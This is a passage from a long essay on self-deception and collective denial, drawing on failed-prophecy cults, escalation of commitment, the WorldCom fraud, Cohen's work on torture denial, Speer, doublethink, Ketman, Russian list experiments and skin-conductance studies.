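Kelly says that Martin recanted, but Martin's own words are less clear. She told the editor of a UFO magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been picked up instead. Yet Martin had sent her followers out into the yard several times to meet the saucers. She was denying that she had ever made a mistake more than admitting one. Whether she was saving face or had really come to remember it that way, she gave up the prophecy and protected her standing as someone who received messages from space. Dissonance theory would predict roughly this, though the book became famous for describing a different response, a burst of recruiting.

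The historian Aaron Gulyas, writing in The Debrief, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. He also doubts that flaws in one study do much to weaken the idea of dissonance. Kelly replies that belief in UFOs was common in the group's circle before Martin's prophecy. The psychologists thought that a failed prediction of Christ's return refuted a particular sect, not Christianity, so by their own standard a lasting belief in aliens doesn't count as continuing to believe the flood prophecy.

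Kelly is right about the claim the book actually made. Gulyas's point still matters for self-deception, because people can drop the part of a belief that events have plainly refuted and keep the part they have built their lives on. Laughead had sacrificed his job for his belief in spacemen and psychic messages, which no failed prediction could refute.

*debunking when prophecy fails*, an online forum discussion, includes a joke at Kelly's expense. The joke is that, if he is right, the psychologists are a better example of their theory than Martin's group, because they saw their own prediction fail and responded by spreading the theory more energetically. This works only if they still believed what they wrote. Kelly thinks they deliberately misled readers, which would make them liars rather than examples of the theory.

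### Other groups whose prophecies failed

Other researchers looked for the same surge in recruiting and mostly didn't find it. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. The members came out with their faith apparently intact but made no special effort to win converts. A Baha'i sect that Robert Balch and his colleagues studied lost members and enthusiasm after its predicted date for disaster passed. Studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses by Joseph Zygmunt and Richard Singelenberg found that failed predictions reduced recruiting.

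Many scholars of religion nevertheless came to believe that groups usually survive failed prophecies. Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) that they believed this partly because groups that fell apart left fewer people to study. J. Gordon Melton's influential 1985 review cited five cases of survival. According to Kelly, two of those groups had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

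In the published case studies, Kelly found that the most common outcome was the end of the group. Groups did better when they based their prediction on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than when they relied on a leader's private revelations. The Millerites, who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, fit this pattern. Most of them gave up the prediction, but some decided that the date was right and that the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of that minority. Martin's followers relied on her alone, so they had no widely shared scripture to reinterpret.

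Many people seem to give up a belief when events flatly contradict it, even after sacrificing a lot for it. Kunda described this kind of limit on what people can justify believing. People can justify what they want to believe much more easily when an investment is failing, because investments rarely fail on a particular day.

### Paying more for a failing choice

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* describes the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played the part of a company's financial vice-president. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. All the students then saw results for the next five years, in which the chosen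 division had either improved or declined. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows how much they gave to the originally chosen division.

| | Division had improved | Division had declined |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Someone else made it | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Only students who had themselves picked a failing division gave it more than half of the new money. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that they wanted the division to recover to prove that their first choice had been right.

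A simpler explanation is that the students gave more money to the division they thought was better. Those who chose a division presumably preferred it, whereas many of those who took over someone else's choice would have preferred the other. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues reported experiments in which people who had not made the first decision, but agreed with it, reinvested about as much as those who had made it. If preference is the whole explanation, Staw's students weren't defending themselves. They may have changed their opinion of the divisions too little, but even that is uncertain, since five bad years don't prove that a division has no future.

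Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues found little sign of escalation in experiments published in 1993, some of which closely followed Staw's. But in a 2012 meta-analysis, Dustin Sleesman and his colleagues found that people tended to escalate more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already spent more.

The second of those findings concerns sunk costs, which are money or effort that one cannot recover. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) had a theatre sell some of its season tickets at a discount to randomly chosen buyers. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 went to 4.1 plays on average, and those with discounts went to 3.3. Nobody had to defend a decision, and it's hard to see what false belief the full-price customers needed. They may just have disliked waste. Richard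 Klein and his colleagues (2014) also found a sunk-cost effect, though a small one, in a project with more than 6,000 participants across many laboratories. They asked people whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather with a ticket they had either paid for or received free.

Managers also have reputations to protect. Cancelling a project means admitting its failure immediately, so they may continue it in the hope of moving to another job before anyone notices. In 1979 Frederick Fox and Staw found that people playing administrators invested more in a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and their superiors had been sceptical of it from the start. A manager in that position may know that the project is doomed and be deceiving his superiors rather than himself.

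### When another attempt is worth it

It can be reasonable to continue after a failure. Suppose that a repair costing £200 has a 50% chance of making a ship worth £500 more. The repair is worth £250 on average, so the owner should try it. If it fails, he has lost £200, but that money is gone whatever he does. He should compare only the cost of another attempt with what it is likely to bring:

try again if *p* × £500 > £200,

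where *p* is the chance that the next attempt will work. The £200 he has already spent appears nowhere in the calculation, so it can't be a reason either to continue or to stop.

The failure should affect *p*, though. If the owner began by treating every success rate as equally likely, one failure should lower his estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. Another attempt would then be worth only about £167, and he should stop. If he keeps telling himself the chance is 50%, every new attempt will look worthwhile. After five failures he will have spent £1,000 in pursuit of £500 without ever having decided to spend that much.

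Self-deception could enter through that estimate. The owner can do the sum correctly and still ruin himself, because each time he finds some special reason why the last repair didn't count. He always knows how much he has spent, but he avoids inferring from the failed repairs how likely the next one is to work. An observer who sees only the spending can't distinguish him from a man with good evidence that the next repair would be different.

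### Small steps at WorldCom

People can also escalate commitments that don't involve money. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that 76% of Californian householders who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving let researchers put a huge, ugly one on their lawn, compared with 17% of those who had received no earlier request. Later experiments found much smaller effects on average. Still, the accounting fraud at the American telephone company WorldCom shows how a person can go from doing a doubtful favour to committing a serious crime without deciding to become a criminal.

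In 2003, Susan Pulliam told the story of Betty Vinson, an accountant at WorldCom, in *The Wall Street Journal*. In October 2000, WorldCom was about to miss its profit forecast. Vinson's superiors told her and her colleague Troy Normand to make up the difference by taking $828 million from reserves that the company had set aside for other bills. Vinson objected that this wasn't good accounting, but she made the entries after her superiors assured her that it wouldn't happen again.

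Afterwards she felt so bad that she planned to resign. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked her and Normand to think of the company as an aircraft carrier with planes in the air, and to stay until the planes had landed. He told them that they had done nothing illegal and that he would take responsibility. Vinson stayed. She earned more than her husband, and the family depended on her health insurance.

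In early 2001 the reserves were too low to cover the gap, so Sullivan proposed recording $771 million of running costs as investment in equipment, which removed them from that quarter's expenses. Vinson made the entries and backdated them. She and her colleagues made similar entries of between $560 million and $941 million in each of the next four quarters, bringing the total to about $3.8 billion. WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, discovered the entries in 2002, and the company went bankrupt that summer. Vinson pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy and served five months in prison.

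Each step made the next one harder to refuse. The first time, Vinson could have said no and lost at most her job. By the second quarter of 2001, saying no meant explaining why she had said yes before, and what her superiors wanted was no worse in kind than what she had already done. Fear for her job explains most of what she did. There is little sign that she came to see the entries as acceptable, although dissonance theory would suggest that she did. She lost weight and slept badly, and she later testified against Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive.

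If Vinson deceived herself, it was probably about the future. She knew from the first day that the entries were wrong, but she could hope that each quarter's entries would be the last, and Sullivan encouraged that hope with his talk of landing planes. It was a reasonable hope in October 2000 but much less so a year later. Ebbers, by contrast, claimed at his trial that he had known nothing about the entries. The judge instructed the jurors on wilful blindness, and they convicted him.

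## Denial shared by societies and regimes

When a government abuses people, millions may know something about it, and they can help each other avoid thinking about it. The sociologist Stanley Cohen grew up in South Africa under apartheid and felt that something was deeply wrong, but for weeks or months at a time he would stop noticing it without meaning to. He wondered why others from similar families, who read the same newspapers and walked the same streets, never seemed to notice.

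*States of Denial* (Cohen, 2001) distinguishes three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say that something did not happen. In interpretive denial, they accept that something happened but say it was something else, such as a "transfer of populations" rather than a forced expulsion. In implicatory denial, they accept the facts and the usual name for them but deny that these oblige anyone to act.

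### Three ways to deny torture

In 1990 Cohen and Daphna Golan began investigating the torture of Palestinian detainees for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem. They found that interrogators routinely used violent and illegal methods, and many other sources confirmed this. Critics replied that it didn't happen, that it happened but wasn't torture, or that it was morally justified.

Only the first of these replies denies the facts. It was also the hardest to sustain, because in 1987 an official commission under the judge Moshe Landau had found that agents of Israel's General Security Service had lied in court for 16 years about how they obtained confessions. It also recommended allowing "moderate physical pressure". People who used that phrase admitted that interrogators used force and disputed only what to call it. Cohen also heard people say, without disputing the facts or the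 name, that nothing could change until there was a political solution and that they didn't want to keep hearing about it.

In April 1995 interrogators questioned a detainee named Abed al-Samad Harizat for fifteen hours and shook him violently by the collar. He collapsed, and died three days later. The High Court refused a request from his family's lawyer to ban shaking, and the next day Cohen overheard two bus passengers casually arguing about what the lawyers meant by the Hebrew word for shaking. In 1999 the court changed its position and ruled that the security service had no authority to use such methods.

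Interpretive denial can be honest, since people disagree about where harsh questioning becomes torture. A good test of honesty is whether someone would use the same word if a hostile country did the same thing to his son. George Orwell wrote in his essay "Notes on Nationalism", which Cohen quotes, that nationalists are good at missing similarities between such cases.

An official who first says that nobody was shaken, then that shaking isn't torture, and finally that it saves lives gives us reason to doubt his first answer. He may be responding to new evidence, but if he had a justification ready, he probably suspected that he would need one. We can't apply this reasoning to a whole society, because a minister may give the first answer, a newspaper the second and a bus passenger the third without any of them contradicting themselves.

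The B'Tselem report got enormous publicity, and newspapers reprinted its drawings of the methods, but people soon stopped discussing it. Most Israelis had served in the army or had a relative who had, so they could also have learned a good deal privately. More information does little to counter implicatory denial, because people in this kind of denial already accept the information. They also may not be deceiving themselves. Some don't care, and some are right that they can't do much. Self-deception is more likely in someone who could easily help but persuades himself that he can't.

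Cohen also distinguishes denial that a state organises from denial that a society slips into by unwritten agreement. Successive Turkish governments have denied responsibility for the massacre of the Armenians, over a million of whom died between 1915 and 1917. The villagers around Mauthausen, a Nazi concentration camp in Austria, needed no state to organise their denial. Forty years later, many of them told the historian Gordon Horwitz that they had seen the smoke and heard rumours but had not really known what was happening. Horwitz thought that some had nothing to forget, because they had never tried to find out. Cohen points out that calling "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the person did know, and it is hard to say how much the villagers knew.

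### Albert Speer and the Posen speech

There is much more evidence about Albert Speer, who ran Germany's war production from 1942 and relied heavily on forced labour. He visited Mauthausen in 1943. At the Nuremberg trial he accepted a share of responsibility for the regime's crimes but said he had not known about the murder of the Jews. The judges sentenced him to 20 years in prison, while several other ministers were hanged.

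In memoirs published in 1969, Speer described a visit in 1944 from his friend Karl Hanke, a regional Nazi leader. Hanke advised him never to accept an invitation to a concentration camp in Upper Silesia, because he had seen things there that he was neither allowed nor able to describe. Speer wrote that Hanke must have meant Auschwitz. He said he had not asked Hanke, Hitler or Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, about it because he did not want to know, and that this deliberate blindness made him responsible for what happened there.

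Speer may have known more than this account of wilful ignorance admits. On 6 October 1943, months before Hanke's visit, Himmler told a meeting of Nazi leaders in Posen, now Poznań in Poland, that the regime was killing the Jews, including women and children. Speer had addressed the same meeting earlier that day. In 1971 the historian Erich Goldhagen argued that Speer must have heard Himmler. Goldhagen weakened his case by attributing to Himmler a sentence that isn't in the speech, although the real text mentions Speer by name. Speer maintained in public that he had left before Himmler spoke, and he produced statements from two witnesses.

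He had admitted the opposite in private. In December 1971 he wrote to Hélène Jeanty, the widow of a Belgian resistance leader, "There is no doubt – I was present" when Himmler announced that all the Jews would be killed. The letter became public in 2007, when his correspondence with her came up for auction in London.

If Speer was telling Jeanty the truth, he could still have avoided learning the details of Auschwitz from Hanke in 1944, but he already knew that the regime was murdering the Jews. His memoirs would then contain a lie presented as a confession of self-deception. Such a lie is persuasive because a man who admits that he shamefully looked away seems too honest to be hiding something worse.

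The best way to tell this kind of lie from self-deception is to compare what the person says to different people. Someone who has deceived himself should give a trusted friend the same account he gives the public, but Speer told Jeanty he had been there while still telling the public he hadn't. His handling of the evidence also helps distinguish the two. His old colleague Rudolf Wolters had removed passages from their wartime office chronicle, including some about evicting Jews from flats in Berlin, and Speer knew this when he gave the cleaned-up version to the German federal archives. Unlike someone who avoids reading a file, someone who approves the removal of incriminating pages almost certainly knows that they incriminate him.

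The letter is imperfect evidence about 1943. Speer wrote it 28 years after the speech and soon after Goldhagen's accusation, which might have affected his memory, and he may have wanted to impress Jeanty with his remorse. He also asked her who would believe that he had suppressed this. In English, at least, "suppressed" could mean that he had kept it out of his mind or only out of his book. He may have done both, thinking about the speech as little as possible for years and then lying about it when Goldhagen brought it up. But by December 1971 he could state the truth plainly, so his later public denials were lies.

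In 1977 Albert Speer went a little further in public, telling a South African Jewish organisation that his main guilt lay in his tacit acceptance of the persecution and murder of millions of Jews. He explained that by acceptance he meant looking away. His biographer Gitta Sereny thought the Nuremberg judges would have hanged him if he had said this at his trial.

### When other people's denial makes the truth worse

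Speer had his own reasons to avoid the truth, but people may also avoid it because those around them do. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in 1972 to describe how cohesive groups of advisers talked themselves into disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Later researchers criticised his account of those decisions. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) shows how denial could spread even if nobody wants to conform, punishes dissent or learns from anyone else.

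In the model, people work on a joint project and all receive the same bad news about it. Each can face the news and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on. People care about their final gains and losses, and about the hope or dread they feel while they wait. Other people's denial can give them more to dread, which makes the bad news more painful to face.

Suppose Ann and Ben own a shipping business. Each can keep sending out ships or stop. Continuing takes effort that the partner values at £2,000. Each partner who continues makes £10,000 for the business if it is sound and loses £40,000 if it isn't, and they share all gains and losses equally. They used to think the business was 90% likely to be sound, but then both get clear evidence that it isn't. Anyone who denies this evidence goes back to being 90% sure. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the hope or dread a person feels over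 the whole wait for the outcome is worth as much as the money they expect to gain or lose.

| What they do (amounts in £ thousands) | Ann's effort | Ann's feelings while waiting | Ann's final gain or loss | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both face the news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann denies it, Ben faces it | −2 | +7 | −20 | −15 |
| Ann faces it, Ben denies it | 0 | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| Both deny it | −2 | +5 | −40 | −37 |

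If Ben faces the news, Ann should too. He has stopped, so she has nothing to dread, and denial would cost her £22,000 for pleasant feelings worth £7,000. But if Ben is in denial, his ships will lose her £20,000 whatever she does. If she faces the news, she will also spend the wait dreading that loss, which is as bad for her as losing another £20,000. Denial still costs her £22,000, but it replaces the dread with hope worth £5,000. That change in her feelings is worth £25,000, so she is slightly better off in denial.

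Ben is in the same position, so they could end up either both facing the truth or both denying it. Both would much prefer to face it together, but neither can bring that about alone. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It depends on denial harming others. If Ben's excessive optimism made him work harder at something that benefits Ann, the truth would be easier for her to bear, and she would have less reason to deny it.

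The model implies that denial spreads most easily among people who share each other's losses and can't leave. It should also spread from managers to employees, because employees suffer more from a manager's mistakes than the manager does from theirs. The model also explains why an organisation might want to protect dissenters before there is any bad news, since everyone may prefer to silence them once it arrives.

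The financial crisis of 2008 provides some evidence. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that managers who dealt in mortgage securities were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell when prices fell. They risked their own money, so they probably believed what they were telling investors. Foote and colleagues found that banks' analysts had estimated fairly accurately how much their investments would lose if house prices fell, but wrongly thought a fall was very unlikely. Neither study shows that optimism spread from person to person as the model describes.

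The model also may not fit Cohen's bystanders well. Ann suffers from Ben's denial, but the denial of Israelis drinking coffee near the interrogation cells hurt the detainees, not other bystanders. The model applies to bystanders only if they care about the victims. A bystander who does care may find the truth harder to face if she expects nobody else to act on it.

It fits the subjects of a dictatorship better. They will suffer from the ruler's mistakes and can do little to prevent them, so they have a reason to believe that he is competent even if nobody threatens them. But dictators do threaten their subjects, which gives the subjects a reason to say they believe things they don't.

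### Doublethink and Ketman

In Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party requires its members to practise doublethink, the holding of two contradictory beliefs at once while accepting both, as in the static paradox. They forget a fact when the Party needs them to and remember it when they have to use it. Orwell adds that they must do this consciously, or they wouldn't do it precisely enough, and also unconsciously, or they would feel that they were being false, which is the dynamic paradox.

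The Party can't abolish the truth altogether, because in the novel two and two have to make four when someone is designing a gun or an aeroplane, even if they may make five in politics. Doublethink therefore requires a person to keep an accurate record of the facts, much as Pinker thinks self-deception does.

Something similar to doublethink can happen in real life without anyone mastering it as Orwell describes it. He wrote in "Notes on Nationalism" that a fact may enter into all of a nationalist's calculations without his ever admitting it, even in his own mind. Such a nationalist still knows the fact. This is more believable than doublethink because he doesn't have to accept two contradictory beliefs, only to act on one and profess the other.

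*The Captive Mind* (Miłosz, 1953) describes a different way of living with an official falsehood. Czesław Miłosz, a Polish poet who had served Poland's communist government as a diplomat before defecting in 1951, wrote that intellectuals under Stalinism dealt with their contradictions by becoming actors. They had to weigh every word before they spoke, and an ill-timed smile or the wrong taste in neckties could make others suspect them. He called this practice Ketman, a word he took from a nineteenth-century French account of Muslims in Persia who concealed their real beliefs from hostile clergy.

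Someone who practises Ketman conforms outwardly but dissents in private. Rechlewicz (2022), in *Double Identity in Czesław Miłosz's The Captive Mind*, describes the varieties Miłosz distinguished. A nationalist praises the Soviet Union while privately despising it. A scientist gives the conference papers the Party expects so that he can do honest research in his laboratory. Such people know what they are hiding, and many enjoy their skill at hiding it.

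Rechlewicz contrasts Ketman with another of Miłosz's ideas, the pills of Murti-Bing, which come from a 1930 novel by Stanisław Ignacy Witkiewicz. In the novel the pills make people cheerful and uninterested in philosophical questions, though their old personalities never quite disappear and they eventually go mad. Miłosz used them as a metaphor for the way intellectuals talked themselves into Stalinism. Rechlewicz thinks they conformed mainly out of fear and self-interest, but few could admit this to themselves, so they gave themselves better reasons. This is self-deception, whereas Ketman is closer to lying. One person could do both by accepting part of the doctrine and feigning enthusiasm for the rest.

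Gustaw Herling-Grudziński, who had survived a Soviet labour camp, and the poet Zbigniew Herbert considered both ideas flattering descriptions of opportunism. They may have been right about why many writers conformed. But Miłosz was distinguishing people who know they are lying from people who come to believe what they say, and opportunists can be found in both groups.

Ketman should leave a person's knowledge intact, but Miłosz doubted that it always would. He wrote that after long enough a man grows into his role so completely that he can't tell his real self from the one he simulates. An essay on the book in Partisan Review (1999) argues that Ketman was a form of resistance, in which people deceived their rulers to keep a separate identity, and not a route to mental captivity.

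The experiments on debaters and student essay writers support Miłosz a little, but they showed only small changes after a few minutes or hours, and nobody has run an experiment in which people play a part for ten years. Miłosz also thought that the role could change what people wanted without changing what they knew. For example, a painter who secretly works beauty into a picture of a collective farm may come to depend on having something to resist, and would not know what to paint if he were free to choose.

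In his novel *The Seizure of Power*, Miłosz imagined a state of mind between Ketman and doublethink. Peter Kwinto, a young intellectual in post-war Poland, realises that the new system works like school. When he expresses an approved opinion, he has to make himself really believe it, but five minutes later he can doubt every word. This would solve Van Leeuwen's problem about the man who convinces himself that there is no food by the river, because Kwinto gets the benefit of sincerity while he is speaking and recovers the truth before he has to act on it. Kwinto is fictional, like Orwell's Party members, but Miłosz had worked for the kind of government that Kwinto wants to impress.

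### Asking people indirectly

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. The term covers Ketman and simpler cases, such as a shopkeeper who puts a slogan in his window to avoid trouble.

Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Suppose that ten citizens will each protest only if enough others already are, and that the numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first citizen protests alone. Now suppose that one of the two who require 2 becomes slightly braver and requires only 1. She joins the first, the next citizen joins them, and soon nine of the ten are protesting, although hardly anyone has changed their mind. In Bénabou's model a group can also switch suddenly from one state to another, but its members have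 to face something they had put out of mind, whereas Kuran's citizens only have to say what they already thought.

Kuran thought that preference falsification can also change what people privately know. If nobody criticises a policy in public for long enough, people who grow up hearing only praise may never think of the objections their parents hid.

Researchers have tried to measure preference falsification in Russia with list experiments. They divide people at random into two groups and show one group a list of, say, three political figures. The other group sees the same list with Vladimir Putin added. Everyone says how many of the figures they support, but not which ones. If the first group supports 1.1 on average and the second 1.9, about 80% of people must support Putin, although nobody has said whether they do.

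Indirect questioning can distinguish Ketman from doublethink. People who practise Ketman know they are lying, so many should answer honestly when researchers ask indirectly, and measured support should fall. People who have really accepted the official belief should give the same answer whether they are asked directly or indirectly.

There was little sign of Ketman in early 2015. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2016) reports list experiments that put Putin's support at about 80%, within 10 percentage points of what people said when asked directly. The same researchers repeated the work between late 2020 and mid-2022. Taken at face value, the new results, reported in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023), put his support 10 to 20 points lower than the polls suggested.

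The researchers warn that lists may make anyone look less popular. To check, they ran the same kind of experiment with the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear criticising. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, 60% of respondents said directly that they supported Castro, but the list put his support nine points lower. If lists understate Putin's support by the same amount, fear would explain only 1 to 11 points of the gap, but the error may not be the same for both men.

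People may be more guarded about the war in Ukraine. Progressive Hub's *Polls Say Russians Support Putin's War* describes an online list experiment that asked about the actions of the Russian armed forces along with three other items, including monthly payments to poor families. Support was 68% when the researchers asked directly and 53% when they used the list. Some of that difference could again come from the method. Putin's approval in direct polls has remained very high, at 85–87% in the Levada Center's monthly surveys in 2024, according to IStories (2024), a Russian investigative news site.

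List experiments can miss Ketman if the people who practice it don't trust the promise of anonymity. They can't detect self-deception, because a person who has convinced himself that he supports Putin will count him on the list just as any other supporter would. The 2015 result makes it unlikely that most of Putin's supporters were knowingly lying, but it can't show how they came to support him.

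People who praise a leader only to stay out of trouble may lead others to support him sincerely, if support depends partly on how popular he seems. In experiments within four surveys, Reuter, Tertytchnaya and their co-authors gave Russians different information about Putin's popularity and found that it changed how many said they supported him. When they combined this with list experiments, the changes in support appeared genuine.

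## Behaviour and bodily signs that contradict what people say

To find out whether a man who sincerely says he supports Putin also holds another opinion, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what he chooses to tell them, such as his behaviour or bodily reactions.

Suppose Clifford's shipowner sincerely says that his hull is sound, but his palms sweat whenever someone mentions it. He may know that it is rotten, or he may only suspect it, dread the cost of an overhaul, or resent having it brought up. Suppose instead that he shows visitors round the ship and always steers them away from the rotten planks, while letting them walk freely over the sound ones. That is much better evidence that he knows, because he couldn't do it without some information about where the rot is. For this to be self-deception, he would also have to be sincere when he praises the hull and have a motive for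 not noticing what he knows. Few experiments meet all of these requirements.

### Failing to recognise one's own voice

In *Self-deception: a concept in search of a phenomenon*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) looked for people who held two opposite beliefs. They defined a self-deceiver as someone who believes a claim and its denial at the same time, is unaware of one of the two beliefs, and has a motive for being unaware of it. The experiment relied on people's dislike of hearing recordings of their own voice, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) explain in *Self-deception as self-signalling*.

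Gur and Sackeim asked sixty students to identify recorded voices and measured their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly at something that startles them or matters to them. Some students failed to recognise their own voice but had the kind of skin response that usually goes with recognising it. They seemed unaware of their mistake. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these students had identified the voice correctly at some level.

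In a second experiment, another 60 students first experienced either a success or a failure. Those who had failed missed their own voice more often, while those who had succeeded more often mistook other people's voices for their own. How people feel about themselves apparently affects their answers, but this doesn't require hidden recognition. When people are unsure, they may be less willing to say "that's me" after a failure and more willing after a success.

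Mele objects that the skin response doesn't show belief. It may take less to make someone's palms sweat than to make them recognise a voice, even unconsciously, so the students may have been sensitive to their own voices without believing anything about whose they were. He also cites experiments by W. Douglas and K. Gibbins, who got similar results with the voices of acquaintances. In *Voice recognition and self-deception*, part of a later exchange, Gibbins and Douglas (1985) described the two sets of results as almost exactly the same. People have no obvious reason to hide an acquaintance's voice from themselves. If the skin responds in the same way to an acquaintance's voice, the response shows at most that the voice was familiar, and a student could find a voice familiar while sincerely thinking it was someone else's.

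A skin response only goes up or down. It rises with surprise, effort, fear and recognition, and an experimenter can't tell from the measurement which of these caused it. Someone who knew that the voice was theirs could do much more with the information, such as bet on it, feel embarrassed about what the voice was saying, or work out when the recording was made.

### Skin responses when people aren't sure they are lying

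Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026), in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, measured people's skin responses when they had to make claims they couldn't be sure were true. Thirty-two young adults did 20 rounds of logic puzzles. After each round they judged whether they had been among the best or the worst. A computer then told them that they were certainly or probably among the best, or certainly or probably among the worst, but this feedback was actually random. Whatever it told them, they had to persuade a woman posing as a lie-detection expert that they were among the best.

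The analysis covered only rounds in which participants themselves thought they had done well. Their skin responses were about 44% larger when the computer had told them they were certainly among the worst than when it had told them they were certainly among the best. After either of the "probably" messages, the responses were about 16% larger than when they were telling the truth. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated themselves 10.5 points less convincing when lying than when telling the truth, and 4.5 points less convincing when unsure. The researchers also recorded activity in two facial muscles and found no clear differences.

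Romano Cappi and colleagues suggest that people who were unsure either told a kind of partial lie or deceived themselves and so lost some but not all of the signs of lying. The first explanation needs fewer assumptions, because a person who thinks there is a fair chance he is saying something false has a reason to be slightly uneasy and may be perfectly aware of it. However, if skin responses closely tracked how likely people thought they were to be lying, "probably among the worst" should have produced a larger response than "probably among the best". The researchers found no significant difference, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one.

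They also argue that the participants met Gur and Sackeim's conditions, because they believed they had done well but had received uncertain feedback. These beliefs are not contradictory, since a student can think she did well and accept that the computer is unsure. There is also no sign that participants were unaware of the feedback, which they had just read on a screen. The study shows that uncertainty affects the body's response to making a doubtful claim, and the researchers call it a preliminary step towards understanding self-deception.

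Skin responses are also a problem for the idea that hidden knowledge helps people deceive others. Mele points out that if an unconscious belief can make someone sweat, it could give him away just as a conscious one would. Someone trying to fool an inspector would therefore do better not to have registered the truth at all.

### The cold-water experiment

Actions can be more informative than sweating, because they often require particular information. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. The students lasted about 30 or 40 seconds, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). The researchers then told them that there were two types of heart, one of which brought a longer and healthier life. They told half the students that people with the better heart could tolerate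 cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half that such people could tolerate it for less time. After a short ride on an exercise bike, the students put their arms back in the water.

Students in both groups tended to change how long they kept an arm in the bucket in the direction that meant good news. Doing so could not improve their hearts, so they were in effect cheating on their own medical test.

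PsyBlog reports that, when asked afterwards, 29 people denied changing their times on purpose and nine admitted it, although many of the nine also claimed that the water had changed temperature. About 60% of those who denied it thought they had the healthier heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it. That fits the idea that the denial made the good news believable, but the 20% is only about two people. If three more of the nine had thought they had the healthier heart, the difference would have almost disappeared.

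Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers believed they hadn't tried to change their times and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that the students tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but he doesn't think the second belief is needed to explain what they did. In his view, it is enough that they wanted a healthy heart and thought that a longer or shorter time would be a sign of one. He compares them to Ann, who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but believes that she just wants to be a lawyer. Her desire for their love can motivate her without her believing, at any level, that it does.

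People can be wrong about why they do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware that something has affected their response, and proposed that they explain the response by judging which causes seem plausible. Students who thought that nobody can control their pain tolerance would conclude that they hadn't controlled their own.

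Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that a motive can't do all this by itself. They argue that whatever shifted the students' times must have registered both how long each student would naturally have lasted and how long he actually did, and that it had to produce new evidence, not just interpret existing evidence generously. This is a good objection to treating the experiment as ordinary biased reasoning, but the natural time may not have to be stored anywhere. A student who hopes to last longer may pay less attention to the pain. One who hopes to give up early may pay more, so that the water really does become unbearable sooner. Their times would shift without any comparison between the natural time and the actual one.

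Tversky later described self-deception in a way that Mele could almost accept. At a colloquium reported by the Stanford University News Service, he compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't tell the production department everything it needs to know. He called self-deception a failure to transmit information rather than "a direct contradiction between two beliefs".

### Denied effort and vague feedback

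Tolerating cold water for a long time is evidence of a healthy heart only if it comes naturally. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, therefore asked people how much effort they had made. In their first experiment, women changed how much pain they tolerated in the direction that supposedly predicted good skin in later life, but their ratings of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. The same thing happened in a hidden-picture search that supposedly measured self-control.

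Fernbach and colleagues think that people divide their belief between two explanations of what they do, free choice and a cause outside their control. Since both usually play some part, people can shift the weight towards whichever explanation suits them. A woman who thinks her endurance is half effort and half physiology can conclude that it is mostly physiology without hiding a fact from herself. This makes the denial less mysterious than Quattrone and Tversky's account did, though she would still have some idea that she was trying.

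The shift seems to depend on people being uncertain about their own behaviour. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) told some people that speed in a dot-tracking task was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence, then asked everyone to go as fast as they could. In four experiments, people deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague, not when it gave precise values. Students who had used an answer key likewise stayed too hopeful after hearing that they were "below average", but not after seeing their actual scores. This sensitivity to the wording of the feedback makes more sense if people were unsure why they performed as they did than if they secretly knew exactly what they were doing.

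### Acting for the sake of what it shows

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take the cold-water experiment as their model of self-deception. They begin with a doctoral student who had nothing to show for about six years' work. Over sherry with friends, she announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When one of them smiled and said she never would, she threw her sherry in his face. She may have believed her own announcement, or she may have known she was unlikely to finish and felt compelled to make it anyway.

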